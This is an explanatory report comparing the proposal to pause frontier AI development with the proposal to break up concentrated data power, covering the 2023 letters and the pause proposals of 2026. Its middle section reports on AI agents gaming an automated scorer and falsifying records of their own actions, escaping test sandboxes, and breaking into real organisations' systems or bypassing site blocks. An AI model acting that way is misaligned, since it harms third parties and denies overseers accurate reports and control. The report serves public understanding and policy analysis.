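# Pausing AI Development or Breaking Up Concentrated Data Power: Two Responses to AI Harms

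## What are the two proposals, and how did they become rivals?

Pausing AI development and breaking up concentrated data power are two proposals for dealing with the actual and potential harms of artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of a pause want governments or companies to halt the training of the most capable AI models, mainly because they fear a catastrophe. Supporters of a breakup think the urgent problem is that a handful of companies control the data, computers and customers on which AI depends. They want governments to split up those companies or use regulation to end that control. The two groups clashed in public over nine weeks in the spring of 2023.

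Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out, or permanently and drastically loses its prospects. With AI, the usual fear is loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Present harms are the damage that AI systems and their makers already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and fraud. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to training or releasing AI models above some level, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability so far.

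Concentrated data power means control by a few firms of the data, computing capacity and user access that AI needs, together with the influence this gives them. "Data" is used as shorthand for all of these because many of the leading AI companies already run popular digital services. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before It's Too Late*, this gives them huge archives and a steady supply of new material from millions of users, neither of which a newcomer has.

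### How a large model is made

To build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a developer first gathers training data. This is an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web, plus whatever private or licensed material the developer can get. The developer also needs computing capacity, known as compute, which includes specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the cloud services that rent them out. During the training run, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a program adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make later predictions slightly better. After weeks or months of this, the model can write, answer questions and produce computer code. The developer usually adjusts it further with the help of people who rate or filter its answers. Finally, the developer deploys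 the model by putting it into a chatbot or another product, selling other firms access to it, or publishing the parameters for anyone to run.

Governments and companies can intervene at each stage of AI development, and by early 2023 some already were. The AI Now Institute's *2023 Landscape* (2023), a report from a policy research group, gives several examples. Italy's privacy regulator used data protection law to ban ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Companies can also restrict each other's access to data. Microsoft threatened to cut off customers' access to Bing search data if they used it to build rival chatbots. Regulators can intervene through compute as well, because it is expensive and few firms own much of it. AI Now cited estimates of 20 million dollars in computing costs to train PaLM, a 2022 Google model, and 3 million dollars a month to run ChatGPT. A regulator can track large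 stocks of chips or forbid a cloud company from owning an AI developer. At deployment, governments can require tests before release, hold makers liable or outlaw particular uses.

The pause campaign targets the training run, a single large project with a start date. Only a few organisations can afford one at the frontier. Campaigners against concentrated power work mostly on data, compute and the routes by which products reach users. Because the proposals have different targets, supporting one does not rule out the other. The quarrel arose from what each side thought the other's warnings would do to public attention and to the companies' position.

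### The exchange of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in mid-March 2023. On 28 March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The institute is a non-profit whose co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype (Fortune, 2023). Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk.

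The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public, verifiable and include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The institute was concerned about familiar social damage, such as propaganda flooding information channels and the automation of fulfilling jobs, but also about "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humanity, and the loss of control of civilisation. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit and strict enough to make a compliant system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, marks that distinguish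 synthetic media from real, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, Future of Life Institute staff wrote that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 could cover every run above some threshold. The pause would leave existing products and most AI research alone. The staff conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

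*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, was the first work in the letter's first footnote. They argued that a language model strings together word sequences according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". They also warned about the energy such models use and about huge, uncurated collections of training text that favour dominant views, and asked whether ever larger models were necessary. According to AI Now Institute, Google forced Gebru and Mitchell out of their jobs leading its Ethical AI team because of the paper. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

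The letter cited as support four people who might have welcomed a halt to ever larger models. They rejected the letter on 31 March, three days after its publication. In a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023), they called it fearmongering and said it ignored three harms already under way.

The first was "worker exploitation and massive data theft" to build products that enrich a few. They had in mind, among others, workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering a model's outputs and artists whose work companies take for profit.

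The four authors also argued that the rapid spread of synthetic media (machine-generated text, images and sound) reproduces systems of oppression and pollutes the supply of information. They connected this to the letter's wording, arguing that talk of "powerful digital minds" encourages people to trust a chatbot's output and shifts responsibility from the company to the product.

The third harm was the concentration of power, which worsens social inequality. They wrote that the companies that claim to be building digital minds "are rapidly centralizing power".

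They attributed the neglect of all three to longtermism, the view that decisions now should give heavy weight to the welfare of the vast number of people who may live in the distant future. They called it a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual results of today's systems, and identified the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation. Their criticism is an early form of the distraction argument, the empirically testable claim that attention to existential risk takes attention or action away from present harms.

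The DAIR statement goes too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter raised machine-made propaganda and asked for watermarks on synthetic media, a measure the statement itself endorses. The criticism holds for worker exploitation and the taking of data. The letter warns that AI might automate away jobs, but it doesn't discuss how companies treat the workers who help build the systems, or whose material they take. On concentration of power, it says only that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" and proposes no remedy aimed at those leaders' companies.

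The four authors proposed regulating companies' conduct. They said companies should have to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and to document and disclose their training data and model designs. Builders should be accountable for what their products produce and responsible for making those products safe. Regulators should prevent exploitative labour practices, and the people most affected by AI systems, including migrants and gig workers, should have a say. The authors named concentration of power as a harm, but they did not ask any government to split up a company.

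Other researchers cited in the letter also complained. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, had argued that current uses of AI could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Her point fits neither camp well, because it treats a present use of AI as a possible contributor to existential risk. Mitchell told the same reporter that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. Tegmark replied that both short-term and long-term risks deserved to be taken seriously. The same day, his institute's staff listed discrimination, damage to workers and "the concentration of economic power" among the harms that concerned them, and wrote that these and the later dangers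 were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

### AI Now and the call for structural reform

By the end of that week both sides had listed concentration as a harm, but neither had proposed to undo it. AI Now proposed that on 11 April, in a report subtitled *Confronting Tech Power*. Several AI Now members had advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American antitrust law, the law against monopolies and agreements that restrict competition.

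The AI Now Institute argued in its report that "there is no AI without Big Tech." It traced the dominance of companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft to three advantages. These companies hold the widest stores of data about people's behaviour. They own the computing infrastructure that AI start-ups rent, which makes the start-ups like "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". They also benefit from talk of a race with China, which casts them as national assets and makes politicians hesitate to restrain them.

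Some of AI Now's proposed remedies would change how the firms behave, through strict limits on the data a company may collect and merger rules that would make a dominant platform prove a purchase harmless before completing it. To change what the firms own, the report urged Congress to pass a package of antitrust bills from its 2021–2022 session. One of these, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, would forbid a dominant platform to own another line of business where the two create a conflict of interest, which competition lawyers call structural separation. Members of Congress had drafted the bill for online platforms before ChatGPT existed, so it was unclear how well it would fit AI developers. AI Now's managing director, Sarah Myers West, made the link to AI explicit later that month in the Financial Times' *Competition authorities need to move fast and break up AI*, but she too did not specify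 which company should sell what.

The FTC had taken an interest in the idea. Lina Khan, then its chair, had pointed to the large companies' advantage in data and computing power and promised to protect competition in AI, MIT Technology Review (2023) reported. The magazine attributed part of the agency's new interest to its advisers from AI Now.

AI Now treated the pause letter as part of the problem. Its report cites the letter in a footnote as an example of the anxiety that, like the excitement, makes large models look like a turning point in science. Elsewhere in the report, AI Now complains of energy drawn "toward far-off hypotheticals". Yet the same report recommends "bans, moratoria" and requiring companies to show that a harmful kind of AI is fit for release before they release it. AI Now wanted these measures to apply to systems that were already hurting people, and it wanted to reduce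 the companies' power at the same time.

### The extinction statement and the replies

The quarrel widened on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. The heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

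The sentence is deliberately short and contains no demand for a pause, a law or a new agency. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks that society was already grappling with, and asked governments and industry to also confront the possible threat to human existence.

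In March, critics had faced a non-profit that wanted the companies to stop, but now the companies' own leaders were signing a warning about the danger while they went on building. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility in its headline that the warning was a marketing ploy. Bender was blunter in a post that Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, comparing the signatories to men who shout about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and the spread of bias. Sara Goudarzi herself concluded, much like the pause campaign, that if AI causes its makers existential worry, perhaps it is time to put the brakes on.

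Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published a more careful reply the same day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of an AI system going rogue, but argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage and would probably do it much sooner. They said that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among the signatories should shut their data centres and hand everything to national governments. But if the danger depended on some unpredictable scientific advance, society should first address the harms it could already reduce.

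The dilemma leaves out a middle position. A signatory could believe that current models cannot wipe anyone out, that some later model might, and that nobody can tell in advance which model it will be. On that view, preparation has to start before the danger is visible. Lazar and colleagues were also guessing when they wrote that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off, since they offered no survey.

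Their other objection does not depend on timing. They wrote that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who use their control of it to gather power and wealth, and that the executives who signed were well placed to do so. They added that the regulations those executives had called for "would further cement their power". This made concentrated power a reason to oppose the remedies proposed for existential risk. Critics later applied the same reasoning to the pause itself. Their entrenchment argument is that a halt would protect the firms already in the lead.

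The debate revived in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The appeal in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, also from 2026, concerned frontier AI as a whole.

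## Which AI harms have been observed, and which are still predicted?

The hacks that led to the September 2026 calls for slower AI development did limited damage, as far as anyone has established. Much simpler automated systems have hurt many more people, in some cases years before ChatGPT existed. Human extinction from AI is still a prediction, though events since 2025 have tested parts of the argument for it.

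### Harms with known victims

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is one of the best documented cases of a government algorithm doing harm. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which benefit claims to investigate. The model gave each claim a risk score, and Amnesty International found in 2021 that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score. Officials then examined the high-scoring claims without knowing why the model had picked them. Over the whole scandal the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and its repayment demands drove many of them deep into debt. The government resigned in January 2021. The model was not the only cause, because officials also singled out families by hand, and the rules let the authority reclaim a full benefit over a small error. The total number of victims is therefore an upper limit on the number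 the model harmed.

Facial recognition has led police to jail innocent people. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, after software matched his old driving-licence photograph to blurred footage of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't disclose that they used the software. As in the Netherlands, people made the final decision and trusted a machine's output too much.

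AI systems directly produce some harmful material, such as sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output that the chatbot had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group couldn't see users' prompts, so the three million may include images that weren't made from a photograph of a real person.

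Other people are hurt while the systems are being built. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling passages about child abuse, torture and suicide. They worked for Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, which needed the labels to train a filter for its models. Only a few dozen people worked on the project, and some described lasting distress. DAIR's response to the pause letter accused it of ignoring this kind of exploitation.

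Criminals have also used frontier models. One group used Claude, Anthropic's model, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in one month, including medical institutions and emergency services, according to Mediafax's *Inteligenţa artificială devine o unealtă majoră pentru infracţiuni, avertizează Anthropic*. Claude also wrote ransom demands tailored to each victim's psychology. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now carry out attacks that used to need a team.

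### Agents that went beyond their instructions

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so it can carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of cases in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems or got round restrictions on websites.

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks (OpenAI, 2026). It had made the models less likely to refuse such requests and left off the filters it uses in its products. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in software inside it and used that to get online. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test.

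Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received an impossible task by mistake and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI first said that the models wanted the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they still joined it.

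Wijk and colleagues found that some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. When the agents gave a reason, they said they were trying to fool the scorer, not the people running the test.

The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site, according to the email security firm Paubox. OpenAI later found that the agents had also accessed four accounts on other services. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI's agents had already hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to researchers interviewed for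 The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

Security specialists disagreed about how much of this was new. In Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), Katie Moussouris of Luta Security called the breach a harbinger of others. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said his firm's agents already got similar results without the latest models. If he is right, these skills had already spread well beyond the frontier developers.

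OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins during exercises in which Claude had to find hidden information on a fictional network. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one exercise, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the third, a research model broke into a company's application, then worked out that the company was real and stopped.

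Anthropic first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend), because Claude had apparently mistaken the internet for a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, acted much the same when given stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four break-ins in all and nothing else as severe.

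Unlike the models in the earlier cases, an OpenAI agent in Australia breached a system without being told to hack anything. On 18 June it was researching public spending on medicine when the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme, blocked some of its requests. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got round the blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files of its own to an internal server. The portal holds aggregate statistics and no patient histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox.

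Anthropic disclosed more cases of this everyday kind on 9 October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. One model ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation after the public tool returned an error. Another took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally costs money. A third sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the department's system flagged as spam. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which didn't process them. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes Anthropic describing the real-world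 impact as minimal.

An agent can disobey without humans losing control of it, and in none of these accounts did an agent resist being shut down. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between its agents. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, but to pass a test. The hacking exercises also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the companies had removed safeguards that their customers' models have.

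OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach. That delay is worrying for anyone who relies on human correction, because nobody can correct a system without knowing what it has done.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The time available to fix such faults depends partly on how fast the models improve. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

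METR relied partly on an index that combines a model's scores on many standard tests. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, Anthropic's progress over that year would have taken about two years.

AI assistance is only one possible cause of a faster climb. Before METR's assessment, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals or spending unusually heavily on one round of training. He doubted that AI had made its researchers productive enough to explain the jump. With the internal data, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

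The estimate may be too high. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

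In May, METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its public claim that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. In November, METR found that Anthropic's August public risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work.

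This is still some way from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, though METR saw signs that its independent contributions would soon grow. One doubling also doesn't guarantee another, because research keeps accelerating only if each improvement in the models speeds it up more than the growing difficulty of further improvements slows it down. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, based on what he called a naive extrapolation.

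### From capable systems to extinction

According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), people who fear extinction from AI usually have one of two routes in mind. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.) One is accident or misuse. AI could give many more people the knowledge to make a biological or chemical weapon, and might help them design a worse one than nature or existing science offers. In 2022 researchers showed that a system for finding medicines could just as easily propose thousands of candidate chemical weapons. Designing a molecule falls far short of killing everyone, but this route doesn't require a rogue AI. The extortion of 17 organisations was a much milder example of AI supplying expertise that a criminal lacked.

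The more prominent route ends with AI systems acting against humanity on their own initiative. Swoboda and colleagues start from the premise that people can't specify exactly what they want, so a system may pursue something they didn't intend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are good evidence for this, because their operators wanted to measure the agents' skill but the agents pursued a passing score.

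The next premise, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal makes certain means useful, such as acquiring resources, staying switched on and protecting the goal from change. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents did collect internet access, accounts and credentials as means to an end, but some of them also deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which doesn't look much like self-preservation. In staged tests, Anthropic has found models taking harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and murder, and it has since reported substantial progress in reducing the blackmail. Such tests show that a model can behave this way under some conditions, but not how often it would do so in real use.

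The argument then depends on capability growing so quickly that a system becomes far more intelligent than people before they have learned to control it. METR's assessment supports the weaker claim that AI is already speeding up its own development, but it doesn't establish that the speed-up will continue until a system is anywhere near that intelligent.

People then discover the mistaken goal and try to correct it, but the system resists because correction would stop it from achieving the goal. By this point, it can anticipate and defeat whatever they try. If its goal conflicts with human survival, humanity dies out. Nobody has observed these last steps outside a staged test, and the conclusion can't be more probable than its least probable premise.

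### What the sceptics got right

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", nobody had seen sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resists correction. Experiments in self-improvement levelled off after one or two cycles, and human researchers devised every major advance in model design from 2023 to 2025. He considered familiar faults such as invented facts and flattery to be ordinary statistical errors. A model that flatters its user is being too deferential, which one would not expect of a machine preparing to take over.

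His evidence on the pace of progress is weaker than it looks. He plots "observed" improvement as a smooth line, but he calculated that line from the growth of compute, using a formula that assumes smooth improvement. It could not have shown a sudden acceleration caused by better research. He also notes that research spending rose from 52 billion dollars in 2020 to a projected 250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on the MMLU test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

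The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are also weak evidence against a future one, because machines have been able to do useful AI research for only a few years.

METR's later finding contradicts El Louadi's picture of steady progress driven entirely by compute, although people still direct the research. His claim that models lack strategic autonomy is hard to maintain in full after hundreds of agents divided up work and ran a hacking campaign over several days. He also wrote that the rate of catastrophic failures had fallen by orders of magnitude every year. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This improvement is much smaller than the one he described. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed the problem.

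No AI system has acted on a lethal goal of its own, and there is no evidence that misalignment becomes impossible to correct above some level of capability. Pause campaigners can still argue for preparing before the danger is visible, but an argument for precaution is not evidence that such a system will ever exist.

El Louadi is also less strict with the harms he considers proven. He lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" among the observable harms, but that figure is a forecast of job losses, just as extinction is a forecast, though a much less extreme one.

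### Expert estimates

Expert estimates of the danger vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 5%. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so these numbers are rough impressions at best.

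In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Months of exchanging arguments did little to narrow the gap. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%.

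All of these figures concern future systems and predate the incidents of 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of harmful autonomous action by its existing models as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It made this assessment before discovering that some of those models had broken into other companies' systems.

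## What would a pause in AI development consist of?

The 2023 open letter proposed a simple pause in which no laboratory would train a model more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Later proposals would stop other activities, such as building superintelligence or using a new model to help design the next one. They also differ on what would start and end a pause, who would decide, and how to check that companies had complied, and several include no means of enforcement.

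The 2023 proposal may have come too early to help with alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He likened this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His objection doesn't apply to the regulators, audits and liability rules that the 2023 signatories also wanted, because governments could have worked on those without a more capable model to study.

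### Banning superintelligence until two conditions hold

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban the development of superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), more than 50,000 people signed the call, including five Nobel laureates.

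A six-month pause ends unless someone justifies extending it, while the ban in the 2025 call would continue until the companies justified ending it. But the one-sentence call doesn't name a body to judge the scientific consensus or measure public support, and it doesn't include a test for superintelligence. A developer can't be sure before a training run how capable the model will be, so a regulator would need a stand-in, such as the amount of computation in the run. In practice, the ban would probably become a compute threshold like the one the institute's staff suggested in 2023, but higher.

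### Pausing when a model fails a test

In 2023, the governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a scheme that ties pauses to test results. Developers or outside evaluators first test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or designing weapons. If a model fails a set of these tests, its developer stops some of its work, such as further training or release. The developer then tells the other frontier developers, and they stop related work too. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and build safeguards against it. The companies resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds, and pause again if another model fails.

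Alaga and Schuett described four ways to hold AI companies to a pause. Public pressure alone might be enough. The developers might instead sign a contract, or hire the same auditor to test all their models and tell them when to stop. A government could also write the pause into law.

Development would stop only after tests found evidence of danger, so a sceptic who expects every model to pass gives up little by agreeing. Testing is the weak point of this approach. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the recklessness that led one of its models to attack real systems. A company also has less reason to search hard for a dangerous capability if finding one would stop its work.

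OpenAI made a looser proposal of this kind on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be how well people could monitor the model. Altman and Brockman also want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit could rise as confidence in safety methods grew.

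To decide where the thresholds lie, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Models can keep improving on this measure after reaching full marks on exam-style tests.

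OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't fully capture what models gain from reasoning step by step, according to *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI also calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The statement includes no numerical thresholds and no request for government enforcement.

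### Slowing AI's work on its own successors

Several proposals from 2026 would restrict the use of AI in research, which METR thinks explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter about this use, and the total later passed 1,300. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders among the signatories.

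The employees asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, read the letter as an argument for creating the option to slow down, in case full automation of AI research turns out to be both close and dangerous. They support preparations that would do little harm if it doesn't.

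By September, Amodei wanted developers to start slowing down. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so they could check its training process as well as its finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman then did the same for OpenAI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

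Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on the plan. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would cover only frontier developers and exempt safety work from the wait. Regulators could also block a training run, or a company's own use of a model, if the risk was unacceptable. The agency would set capability thresholds that companies could pass only with matching improvements in safety, but Amodei gave no values for the thresholds. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

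The wait is supposed to slow a loop in which better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. But researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If a company finished a new model every two months, a 60-day wait would leave its researchers only one model behind.

For that reason the gain in time is modest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a mathematical model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses it to estimate that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate for superintelligence (ASI) on the same group's model. The two estimates are therefore not independent, and Lifland calls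 his own highly uncertain. Both are far short of the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also describes stronger restrictions. The American government could begin by temporarily halting all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the halt is to make companies spend all their compute on inference (running finished models) for outside customers. The companies would still earn money but have no compute left for training.

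A longer-lasting rule might reserve 70% of a developer's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Much research serves both safety and capability, so an auditor would struggle to classify it. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety share. A company could still use that share to make its models more capable, but its rivals could use the discoveries for free.

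Instead of these quotas, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This is Amodei's waiting period, but three to four and a half times as long. It would have the greatest effect if AI were accelerating research quickly, so people who doubt it will have less reason to object.

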